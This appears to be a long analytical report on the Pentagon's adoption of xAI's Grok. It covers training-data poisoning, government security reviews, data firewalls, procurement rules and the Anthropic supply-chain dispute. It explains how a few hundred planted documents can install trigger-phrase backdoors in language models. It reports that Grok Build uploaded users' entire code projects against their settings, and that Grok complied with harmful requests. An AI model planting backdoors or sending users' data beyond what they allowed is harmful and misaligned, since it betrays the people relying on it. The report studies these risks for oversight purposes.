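Data poisoning means planting content so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. False search results affect one answer, but poisoned training data changes the model's weights, so its effects follow the model wherever it is used, including on a classified network that has never been connected to X.

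Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would put the largest models out of reach. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and mixed in documents meant to install a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase. The behavior they chose, producing gibberish, was harmless.

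About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work on models of every size tested, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The attack did not work reliably with 100 documents.

The number is probably constant because the trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else, so no genuine text counteracts the planted documents during training. Changing what a model tells everyone about a famous war would be much harder, because the planted documents would compete with vastly more genuine ones. The result therefore suggests that the main danger is hidden triggers rather than mass persuasion. An agency that feeds foreign documents into its model all day would also give outsiders many chances to supply a trigger.

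It is unclear how far the finding applies to Grok, which is far larger than any model in the study and whose developer presumably filters its data. Further training on clean text also weakened the backdoors, though such training does not always remove them. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data, and three of their four kinds of attack survived the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

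Still, 250 documents is a small number on X, where one person can write that many posts in a week. Most news sites and encyclopedias have editors who might notice, but X lets anyone publish and gives xAI public posts by default.

### Warnings inside the government

US agencies had raised concerns of this kind before the Pentagon let Grok into classified systems. The main account is The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026), which cited people familiar with the reviews. They said that in a classified review of language models in November 2024, the NSA found security concerns about Grok that it did not find with other models, including Claude. The finding deterred parts of the Pentagon from using Grok.

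Under the Biden administration, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office also declined to pursue Grok, partly because the sources of its training data were difficult to trace. A buyer who cannot find out which documents went into a model cannot check them for poisoning. The office also objected that xAI had done too little red teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses.

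The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, also had doubts about Grok. It had made the model available to agencies through a 2025 purchasing deal, but FedScoop noticed that Grok was missing from USAi, the GSA's platform for trying out AI models. In early 2026 officials followed instructions to put xAI's logo on the platform, but still offered no Grok model there. Meanwhile, a GSA team had circulated a report criticizing Grok for "unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that it complied with harmful requests when nobody had added extra safeguards. Josh Gruenbaum, who runs the GSA's purchasing arm, replied that the agency had followed its established procedures.

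People who had reviewed Grok for the government told The Wall Street Journal that recent tests had shown it to be more susceptible than other models to data poisoning. Of the reported claims, this one is the most relevant to the risk from X, but the tests are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether they concerned the training data, live search or both. The NSA review is two years old, and xAI has released several generations of Grok since. These accounts are good evidence that officials in several agencies had serious doubts, but only weak evidence about the version now on GenAI.mil.

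Officials did see one use for a model with weak guardrails. They found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is helpful in war games.

Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, left in February 2026, partly over concerns that safety had become an afterthought, according to the newspaper's sources. His team had circulated memos about Grok's problems. Department spokesman Sean Parnell said only that the department was excited to have xAI on board and looked forward to deploying Grok. Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* pointed to a letter from more than 30 organizations urging the White House budget office to bar Grok from federal agencies.

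On March 15, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask for the agreement on classified systems and every message about it between the department and Musk or xAI (Warren, 2026). She asked which safeguards would stop Grok from leaking military information and what protected it from data poisoning. She also asked whether the department had required xAI to fix the problems that the NSA and GSA had found, and had tested Grok as it tests other equipment. She requested answers by March 30, in unclassified form where possible.

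The letter contains little new evidence, since Warren took the poisoning and NSA claims from the newspaper. She also cited the hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations that turned up in Google results in 2025. A badly designed share button, not a break-in, exposed those conversations by creating public web pages.

One of her questions was whether the Pentagon planned to put Grok into critical operational systems. Cameron Stanley answered it in June, when he said in a sworn statement in the NAACP case that Grok was in the Maven targeting system.

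## Data firewalls between platform, laboratory and government

Installing Grok on a military network does not by itself give analysts access to X's databases or let xAI see what the analysts ask. Whether either happens depends on the data firewall, which is the set of technical, contractual and staffing barriers meant to stop data passing between a consumer platform, a laboratory and a government customer. xAI's barriers have to work in both directions and also between Musk's own companies, which now share an owner.

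| Barrier | What it should hold back | Main means | Who can check | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform to government | Private messages, account records, the social graph, live posts | A copy of the weights on an isolated network | The agency | Someone connects a search tool or imports a feed |
| Government to laboratory | Prompts, documents, answers, logs | Government-run servers, zero retention, no-training promises | The agency and its assessors | Staff use an unapproved version, or the software sends more than they realize |
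| Inside the company | Data moving between X, xAI and SpaceX | Access limits, separate teams, logs | Mostly the company itself | A manager or the owner orders an exception |

### From the platform to the government

The strongest and simplest barrier is for the supplier to copy the weights file to government-controlled servers on a network with no route to the internet, where staff query that copy. X's databases stay outside that network, so no prompt can make the model fetch a direct message or a list of followers from them. Analysts can get only what the weights retained, which for an ordinary user's post is close to nothing.

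The agency's network engineers can check this barrier by confirming that the servers have no outside connection, but X's users can't, and nobody has to tell them if it changes.

The barrier fails when someone deliberately opens it, for instance by importing posts in bulk or by turning on live search in a connected version. An IL5 rating doesn't prevent this, as Gemini's web search on GenAI.mil shows. The barrier also doesn't stop an agency from getting X's data in other ways, such as through legal orders or resellers.

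### What accreditation examines

When asked whether these systems are safe, officials usually point to accreditation. The civilian program is FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which assesses the security of a cloud service once so that many agencies can rely on the result. The supplier documents how it meets a long list of controls, such as encryption, access rights, logging and incident response. An outside assessor then tests the controls, and an agency authorizes the service.

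xAI started selling to civilian agencies before it had this approval. Under the deal that GSA (2025) announced in September 2025, agencies could have Grok for $0.42 each for 18 months, with an "upgrade path" to accredited versions. By April 2026 xAI was seeking FedRAMP's High authorization with the Department of Agriculture as its sponsor, according to FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization*. That level involves more than 400 controls and could take a couple of years. In May, FedRAMP's public marketplace still listed Grok for Government with no authorizations. The Treasury, the health department and the federal personnel office were already using Grok to varying degrees.

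Competitors have moved faster through 20x, FedRAMP's newer fast track. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise had a Moderate authorization. In November the AI search company Perplexity became the first to be certified at about that level under the full version of the process (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*).

The Pentagon has its own scale, the Impact Levels, which adds military requirements to FedRAMP. At IL5, the supplier must keep government work separate from other customers' work and let only US persons (citizens, nationals and permanent residents) administer it. At IL6, which covers Secret data, administrators need security clearances. The Department of War accredited Grok at IL5 for its August 2026 launch, giving the military version a stronger credential than the civilian one had in the spring.

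Both schemes assess the environment where a model runs. IL5 approval covers that environment and the information it may handle, but does not establish whether the model is accurate or suited to a task, as eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* pointed out. FedRAMP's rules for AI go a little further. Under FedRAMP's (2025) criteria, a supplier seeking priority treatment must guarantee that whatever a model learns from a customer's data stays in that customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise. This protects the agency, but none of the criteria covers the data used to train the model before the agency bought it.

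A model could therefore contain a backdoor from 250 planted posts, or have memorized an activist's phone number, and still pass, because the disks would be encrypted, the administrators would be American and the logs would be in order. The schemes were designed for cloud storage and office software, where the supplier's product doesn't contain other people's words, so this isn't a flaw in them. But an official who cites IL5 in response to a question about X data hasn't answered it.

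### From the government to the laboratory

Data flowing the other way consists of prompts, uploaded documents, the model's answers and logs of all three. Four kinds of protection are common, and they differ a good deal in what a customer can verify.

The most reliable firewall is a separate copy of the model running on government servers, because the laboratory never receives the prompts. The laboratory will still want some data back, such as error reports or usage statistics, and its engineers may need access when the system breaks. Access logs record who looked at what, and clearance rules limit which engineers are eligible.

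If the laboratory hosts the model, the agency using it depends on the laboratory's promises about data. A no-training promise is weaker than zero retention, because the laboratory can still keep prompts as long as it doesn't use them to adjust the weights. The agency has almost no way to detect a breach of a no-training promise from the model itself, since membership inference, which tests whether particular data was used in training, works poorly on large models. Under zero retention, an agency that suspects misuse will find no records at the laboratory to investigate, but it can keep its own logs.

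The general terms for ChatGPT's military version are public. It keeps data within its environment and does not use it to train OpenAI's models, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Neither that article nor the Pentagon's launch notice gives an equivalent assurance for Grok. The contract probably contains one, but the public can't see it.

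On February 9, 2026, a week after SpaceX bought xAI, six senators wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter released by the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026). They asked whether X or any third party would have access to the department's prompts, outputs or logs, and what the department would do if SpaceX, already one of its contractors, gained such access. They requested answers by March 2. The August notice, published almost six months later, did not address either question.

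### How well that barrier has held

The most common way around a data firewall is for government staff to use a version of the product outside it. In May 2025, Reuters' *Musk’s DOGE expand Grok AI in US govt, raising concerns* reported, citing three sources, that Musk's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), was using a customized Grok to analyze government data and prepare reports. Two of the sources also said that DOGE staff had told Department of Homeland Security officials to use Grok, which the department had not approved. The department denied that DOGE had pushed any employees toward particular products.

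Reuters could not determine which data DOGE had entered or how it had set up the customized version of Grok. The report is decent evidence that DOGE used Grok on federal data, but it contains no evidence that any of the data reached xAI's training sets. Nobody outside DOGE could rule that out, because the arrangement had bypassed the people responsible for checking. Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, worried about data leaking back to xAI and about who had access to the custom version.

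Weaknesses in data firewalls were not limited to Grok. Homeland Security had a sensible policy on paper, which let staff use approved commercial chatbots for non-sensitive material and an internal chatbot for more sensitive records. In May it shut off all the commercial tools, including ChatGPT, because it suspected workers of using them improperly with sensitive data.

Two months later a DOGE employee, Marko Elez, accidentally published a private key that let anyone query more than four dozen of xAI's models, as KrebsOnSecurity, a security news site, reported. Elez had been given access to sensitive databases at the Social Security Administration and at the Treasury, Justice and Homeland Security departments. There is no sign that the key exposed the databases, but Elez held credentials on both sides of the barrier at the same time, which staffing rules are supposed to prevent.

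Ordinary customers have fared worse. According to *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025), search engines were found in August 2025 to have indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations, some containing medical questions, business details and at least one password. Grok's share button exposed them without warning users that the links would be public. Shortly before, a similar OpenAI feature had exposed about 4,500 conversations, though it did carry a warning, and it was removed after the press noticed. Musk used the OpenAI incident to promote Grok.

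A share button on a consumer website has little relevance to a military deployment, and search engines would not have access to a defense network. The other well-documented failure is more relevant because it involved software that professionals install on their own machines.

### Grok Build

In July 2026, a researcher using the name cereblab caught xAI's coding tool, Grok Build, uploading customers' code. *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026) describes the method, which any agency could copy. The researcher planted a file containing a unique marker in a software project, routed the tool's traffic through a program that decrypts and records it, and told Grok to reply "OK" and open no files. Grok Build still uploaded the whole project with its full history of changes, and cereblab found the marker after rebuilding the project from the captured upload.

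In a larger test on a 12-gigabyte project of random files, the exchange with the model totaled 192 kilobytes. A separate channel to cloud storage had carried 5.1 gigabytes by the time cereblab stopped recording.

Turning off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the uploads. The Hacker News (2026) explained that the setting controlled whether xAI could train on the data, and that users had no visible control over whether the data left their machines. The same distinction applies to government contracts, where a clause against training would not forbid an upload. Two rival tools, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, did not upload whole projects in cereblab's comparison.

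cereblab was careful about what the test left open. It did not show that xAI trained on the files or that anyone there read them. An early draft had even concluded that the uploads failed, because the first measurement watched only one process on the computer and a different process was sending the data. An inspector who checked only the obvious connection would have cleared the product.

xAI's account differs somewhat from cereblab's. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, the company said that it had respected users' choice to disable uploads, and that retention had been on by default in the early beta except for customers with zero data retention. Both accounts could be true if xAI meant a control that cereblab never found. The company also published the tool's source code and promised to delete everything it had retained. Outsiders can now inspect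 what the tool does on a user's computer, but they still can't see what happens on xAI's servers.

Musk promised that the uploaded data would be "completely and utterly deleted". No independent audit had confirmed this when TNW's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI's cloud* appeared, and Axios noted that customers had no clear way to verify it. xAI had stopped the uploads from its own servers, and it could have resumed them the same way because a later version of the program still contained the upload code. Testing a tool gives an agency little assurance about how the tool will behave later if the supplier can change its behavior from outside.

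### Between staff and owners

A data firewall inside a company has to restrain people who answer to the same management. The best-documented case at X of data collected for one purpose being used for another dates from before Musk bought the company. From 2013 to 2019, Twitter asked users for a phone number or email address to secure their accounts, and more than 140 million people supplied one. Twitter then let advertisers match those details against their own customer lists. It disclosed the practice itself in 2019 and called it inadvertent.

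The company was already under a 2011 order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) not to mislead users about how it protected their information. In May 2022 it agreed to pay $150 million, a little over a dollar for each person affected. A new order barred it from profiting from the data and required it to offer a sign-in method that needed no phone number, limit employees' access to personal data and undergo regular independent assessments. The company had said the phone numbers were for security, but no technical control restricted them to that purpose, and they were misused for six years while the 2011 order was in force.

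The new order had some effect after Musk took over. X's chief privacy, security and compliance officers all resigned in November 2022. The next month, Musk told staff to give outside journalists sweeping access to the company's systems, according to a letter that the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, sent to Congress in 2024. Longtime security employees objected, kept the journalists off the systems and had company staff look things up for them. So a firewall can restrain an owner, at least when it has legal force and employees are willing to rely on it.

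The boundaries between Musk's companies have become harder to see. In 2025 an xAI employee accidentally published a key that gave access to at least 60 private models, including one named "grok-spacex-2024-11-04", according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). The name suggests that xAI had built a model for SpaceX about 15 months before SpaceX bought xAI. GitGuardian, a company that scans for leaked keys, alerted the employee on March 2, but the key still worked on April 30, almost two months later.

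In August 2026 Musk told SpaceX employees that Grok would train on the "sum total" of the company's information, including their own work. *'It will inherit your thoughts'* (Hong, 2026) noted that SpaceX had not detailed which information it would use. The law would keep classified material out, and SpaceX presumably has staff who know this. But SpaceX launches military satellites and sells Starshield to the government, so its unclassified email and schedules contain information about government customers. If the consumer Grok trains on those, data will have passed from the government side to the laboratory without a security breach.

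The name Starshield AI, used for the Pentagon's version of Grok, suggests a separate unit, but the launch notice does not describe how its staff and systems are separated from those that run the consumer chatbot.

### Taking posts back out of a model

A firewall cannot remove posts that have already shaped a model's weights. If the Irish regulator ended its inquiry by ruling that xAI had trained on Europeans' posts unlawfully, xAI could not find those posts in the weights and delete them, because every other training text adjusted the same weights.

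The sure way to remove posts from a trained model is to retrain it without them, which for a leading model takes months and is very expensive. To make this cheaper, Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed dividing the training data into portions, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. A deletion request then requires retraining only one of the models. This works for small classifiers, but developers of large language models train a single model on all the data, because many small ones would perform much worse.

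Approximate unlearning adjusts the weights of a trained model, for example by reversing the direction of the usual training updates so that the unwanted text becomes less probable. It often hides knowledge without removing it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. On the other facts, the models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning.

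The practical damage from using posts may be modest, since the weights keep so little of any one post. The remaining objection is that users lack control, because withdrawing permission can stop future training on their posts but can't undo the training of the model a soldier is using today.

Regulators can order a company to destroy a model, as the FTC did in 2021 with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The company had trained face recognition on its users' photos and offered the technology to businesses, police forces and the military. It had to delete the face recognition models it had built with users' images, along with the photos from closed accounts. This is the closest precedent for a social platform that sells AI to an army.

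Enforcing a deletion order would be harder with Grok. An order against xAI would bind the company, but the Defense Department controls any copy on a classified network. The department might replace its copy anyway, because models go out of date quickly, but a court would probably hesitate to order a military command to delete software it was using in a war.

### Weights that anyone can download

Once a laboratory publishes a model's weights, a firewall cannot keep a military from using them. In November 2024, Reuters reported on ChatBIT, a Chinese military chatbot built on Meta's Llama 2. Six researchers from three institutions, two of them part of the People's Liberation Army's main research body, the Academy of Military Science, had presented it in a paper that June. They had further trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on about 100,000 military dialogues, for gathering intelligence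 and supporting operational decisions. They reported that ChatBIT outperformed some models about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not say how they had measured this or whether the army was using it.

Meta replied that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". It also called a single outdated model irrelevant, given how much China was investing in its own AI. The second point has held up better, because Chinese laboratories now publish the strongest open-weight models and the PLA does not need Llama. Meta's license relied on whoever downloaded the model to follow its terms, since Meta could not see who was running the model or switch it off.

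Meta left its own platforms' data out of Llama 2, so the PLA did not get any Facebook posts through ChatBIT, which was built on that model. Meta trained Llama 4 on public posts from its platforms, so any army that has downloaded it has whatever the model retained from those posts.

Open weights give a government customer one advantage, which is that Meta never sees its prompts. The barrier from government to laboratory is then about as strong as it can be, but there is no barrier to stop any platform data encoded in the weights from reaching the government.

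### Project Texas and TikTok's joint venture

The fullest attempt to build a firewall around social media data was Project Texas, a reorganization that TikTok said cost more than $2 billion. The project was unrelated to military AI. TikTok undertook it because the US government feared that Beijing could make ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, hand over Americans' data or manipulate what they saw.

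Project Texas combined nearly every kind of barrier. TikTok moved US users' data to servers run by Oracle, the American software and cloud company. Only staff of a new subsidiary, TikTok US Data Security, were to have access to protected data, and TikTok proposed that the government approve the subsidiary's directors. Oracle would inspect the source code and build the app from the inspected code. A 90-page draft agreement would have let the government shut TikTok down in the United States for certain violations.

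The barrier was designed to leave some data outside it. This included Americans' public videos, which have to reach viewers in other countries, and business statistics that TikTok's managers abroad wanted.

Employees were the weak point in TikTok's data controls. In June 2022 BuzzFeed News reported, citing recordings of internal meetings, that engineers in China had repeatedly accessed US users' data. That December ByteDance admitted that employees had looked up journalists' TikTok data, including their IP addresses, to find out who was leaking to them, and it dismissed four people. In January 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that managers sometimes told staff to share US data with colleagues without going through official channels, despite the barrier TikTok had spent years building.

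The government rejected the plan. In court in 2024, the Justice Department argued that the software behind TikTok had about two billion lines of code, that Oracle had estimated a review would take three years, and that much of the code would have changed by then. It also argued that the government lacked the means to monitor ByteDance's compliance and could not trust the company to comply without monitoring. A federal appeals court accepted that judgment, and in January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law requiring a sale.

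In January 2026 TikTok's US business passed to a joint venture. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment company MGX each hold 15%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. The venture stores US users' data in Oracle's cloud and has promised to retrain the recommendation algorithm on American data. ByteDance keeps some functions, such as e-commerce and advertising, that connect the American app to the rest of TikTok.

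The TikTok venture's data arrangement is much stronger than anything X has announced. But Oracle, which hosts the data and checks that the venture follows its security rules, owns part of the venture. It is also a defense supplier, one of four companies that in 2022 won places on a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. There is no public evidence that Oracle has passed TikTok data to the military, but the venture was designed to keep out Beijing rather than American agencies, and it would do little to stop a lawful request from Washington.

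### What an auditable firewall would need

A firewall is auditable if someone other than its owner can test it and detect failures. Several such tests already exist, and most cost little compared with a $200 million contract.

An agency could test the barrier between government and laboratory by repeating cereblab's experiment on its own deployment. It would plant documents containing unique markers, record all traffic leaving the network (from every process, given how the first measurement went wrong) and search the recordings for the markers. It would have to repeat the test at unannounced times, because a supplier can change a hosted product overnight. If the model runs on the agency's own servers, the agency could also compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights file and software when it tests them, and refuse to run anything that doesn't match.

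Checking X's opt-out is harder but possible. An auditor could open 20 accounts on X, turn training off for ten of them, and have each account post its own random nine-digit number several hundred times in differently worded sentences. After the next version of Grok came out, the auditor would try to get it to produce the numbers. The model would have a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing a given number, so a single number from an opted-out account would be strong evidence of a breach. The other ten accounts would serve as a control. If the model couldn't produce their numbers either, perhaps because xAI filters out repetitive posts, the test would be inconclusive and need a better design.

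Other parts require cooperation. xAI would have to give a cleared inspector a record of its training sources, detailed enough to trace a suspicious document and to confirm that protected accounts and direct messages are absent. A similar record would show which SpaceX material has gone into which model. The people who run the government version should have no access to X's user database, and logs proving this should be stored where xAI's administrators can't edit them. Contracts would need to limit what data leaves the network and how long the supplier keeps it, separately from any promise about training.

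The auditor's independence may be the hardest requirement to meet. X's employees could resist Musk in 2022 partly because a federal order backed them. An auditor hired and paid by SpaceX has no such backing, and neither does a Pentagon office that wants the product to keep working. To be independent, the auditor would need to answer to a regulator or to Congress, have a term that SpaceX cannot cut short, and be free to publish at least whether each test passed.

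## Procurement rules and contract terms

Many data firewall protections, such as a promise not to train on prompts, exist only if the buyer writes them into the contract. Federal rules now require agencies to do this for the government's own data, but don't require them to check whether the people whose posts trained a model agreed to that use.

### How an agency buys a model

A prototype agreement, formally an "other transaction", lets the Department of Defense pay a company to try out a technology without following most of the ordinary contracting rules. Anthropic's 2025 award, worth up to $200 million over two years, was a prototype agreement, and xAI's award of the same size presumably was too. If the trial succeeds, the department can often move to a larger production contract without a new competition.

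Civilian agencies can buy through OneGov, a program in which the GSA negotiates one price for the whole government. xAI's agreement to supply Grok for $0.42 per agency runs until March 2027, and FedScoop reported that it followed delays linked to controversies at the company. OpenAI was then charging agencies $1 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025). xAI would collect only $168 from 400 agencies and has promised its own engineers to help them, so it is evidently accepting a loss to get into government offices.

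These low prices are temporary. By November 2026, GSA's *Buy SI* listed OpenAI's and Anthropic's products at a percentage discount on normal usage charges, while Grok and Google's Gemini still cost less than a dollar per agency. An agency whose staff rely on Grok could face a much larger bill in April 2027. A 42-cent order is also far below the amount at which federal rules require buyers to compare suppliers.

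Agencies also get models through intermediaries. The GSA sends buyers of Grok to a reseller, and the Pentagon used Claude through other companies' platforms. The developer's terms then reach the government through another company's contract, which makes it harder to establish who promised what.

Vetting varies with the sensitivity of the work. The GSA tells agencies to buy only cloud services that have FedRAMP authorization or are seeking it, and to try a product on a small group of users first. Vetting takes longer for classified work. Anthropic waited 18 months for its Top Secret facility clearance. Before using each new Claude model, the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested it by comparing its answers with those of people and other models. These tests can measure how well a model does a task, but they can't identify whose posts were used to train it.

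### The White House rules

The main purchasing rule is the White House Office of Management and Budget's 2025 memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. Contracts under it must permanently bar vendors from training commercial models on "non-public inputted agency data and outputted results" without the agency's explicit consent. Vendors may collect and keep agency data only when the contract reasonably requires it. A tool that uploaded an agency's files the way xAI's Grok Build did would therefore probably breach the contract, even if the vendor never trained on them.

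The memorandum also requires contracts to let agencies evaluate a product regularly after buying it. Agencies should run these evaluations on test data that the vendor can't see. They should also consider requiring vendors to give notice before adding a feature, which would matter if xAI switched on X search in a version that an agency had approved without it.

The privacy section covers "Federal information" about identifiable people, which means records that an agency or its contractor handles for the government. It therefore does not cover the posts that xAI collected for its own product. Agencies must also consider privacy risks throughout a purchase, so an official could ask how X obtained permission, but no one is required to. A vendor needs an agency's explicit consent to train on the agency's data, whereas X shares users' posts for training unless they turn the setting off.

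The rule in M-25-22 doesn't apply to intelligence agencies or to AI in national security systems, which include systems for intelligence, command of forces and weapons. Grok's work in Maven is therefore exempt, though routine office work on GenAI.mil may be covered. The rule applies to solicitations issued from September 30, 2025, and to later renewals of older contracts. The Pentagon made its awards in July, and the GSA announced the Grok deal on September 25. Read strictly, the rule may not cover either agreement until renewal, although the GSA says its OneGov deals support the memorandum.

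A companion memorandum, M-25-21, governs how agencies use AI. It sets extra requirements for "high-impact" uses, in which a model's output is the main basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to services. According to the National Law Review, agencies must provide human oversight, offer remedies or appeals to the people affected, and stop using systems that don't comply. They must also publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. If a civilian agency refuses someone a benefit because of a profile drawn from X posts, that person should therefore have a way to appeal. The memorandum exempts national security systems, so it would not provide an appeal for someone on a military intelligence list.

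The rule closest to a requirement to disclose training data is meant to detect ideological bias. In December 2025, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* implemented President Trump's order against "woke AI". Agencies must request documents from language model vendors, including model or data cards that summarize how the vendor trained the model, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. A vendor could probably satisfy the request with a sentence saying that it trained on public internet data, which is roughly what xAI already says.

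A 2024 memorandum, since replaced, encouraged agencies buying face recognition and similar tools to consider whether the vendor had collected its training data lawfully. A similar half-page provision for language models could have agencies ask vendors which of their own platforms supplied personal data, whether users of those platforms could refuse, and from what date.

Congress has paid more attention to security. The defense authorization act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the Pentagon to write security requirements for its AI suppliers that cover data poisoning, and to set up a team to assess the models it uses. These provisions may lead the department to ask xAI about the sources of its training data, but the purpose would be to detect malicious posts, not to check whether other users had given permission for the use of theirs.

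### "Any lawful use"

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which it buys AI services. The standard doesn't address how the vendor built the model.

In March the GSA drafted a clause that would extend the approach to civilian contracts. Vendors would have to license their models for any lawful government purpose and could not train on government data. The GSA's buying guidance, updated on November 25, still directs agencies to the two 2025 memoranda and does not mention the clause.

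Suppose an analyst loads public posts by two million people onto a classified network and asks a model to infer each person's home town, religion and politics. If the law allows this, xAI has agreed not to object. The "any lawful use" term therefore gives X's users no protection beyond surveillance law, which is permissive about data an agency can buy or collect in public.

### How the Anthropic dispute unfolded

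US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the military had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. For a long time nobody seemed to object to these limits, and the Pentagon granted Anthropic its clearance and the $200 million award while they were in force.

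The fullest account of the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which is based mostly on facts that neither side contested. In the fall of 2025, the two discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on Claude's use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons.

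Starting in December, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft language by email. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons and that using it for domestic surveillance could collect more information about Americans than the user intended. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

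On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that no vendor would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the standard. Otherwise, the department would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or it might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats don't fit together well, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable.

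Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to the Associated Press story *Judge* (Huamani, 2026).

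On March 2 Michael signed the memorandum that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. The formal designation is dated March 3. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote "I think we are very close here". The email is hard to explain if Michael believed that Anthropic might sabotage a military operation, though it doesn't prove that the fear was insincere.

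### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Lin heard the case under the older one, which defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On August 27 she ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and misapplied the statute. She also found that the statute did not allow Hegseth to order contractors to stop all business with the company.

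The government's technical case had shrunk by then. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during an operation. Once it was undisputed that the company had no such access, the government cited the risk of a poisoned update instead. Justice Department lawyers also argued that models are too large and opaque to inspect like hardware. This is equally true of Grok and ChatGPT, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other such models. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic.

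Lin ruled that the department could not punish a company across the whole economy for criticizing it, but she didn't give Anthropic a right to set limits on the military. She wrote that the department was free to choose its suppliers, and her order let it end its contracts lawfully.

Challenges under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed financial harm to one company against interfering with the supply of AI "during an active military conflict". The designation therefore remained in force after Lin's ruling, and the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain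 risk' despite court ruling* quotes Michael saying so.

On September 25 the appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The act covers anyone who might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation. Anthropic argued that the list describes hostile acts. The majority read each word separately and required no motive, so "deny" means only declining to allow something. It considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had deceptive saboteurs in mind and that the majority's reading makes a supplier a risk simply for being willing to enforce a restriction the department finds unreasonable.

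CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in the case, presents the ruling as a threat to all contractors. Even allowing for CCIA's bias, the dissent's point is serious for a platform owner. If Meta offered to sell a model on condition that no agency use it to profile Facebook's users, the department could refuse the condition, as any buyer can, but it might now also treat Meta as a supply chain risk. The majority's reading could also work against careless vendors. If motive is irrelevant, software that uploads a customer's files by default might count as extracting data.

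Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. That is a small sample, and none of the cases involved the Pentagon's wartime suppliers. For now, the military excludes Claude, but the GSA offers it to civilian agencies at a 40% discount.

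### What the other vendors accepted

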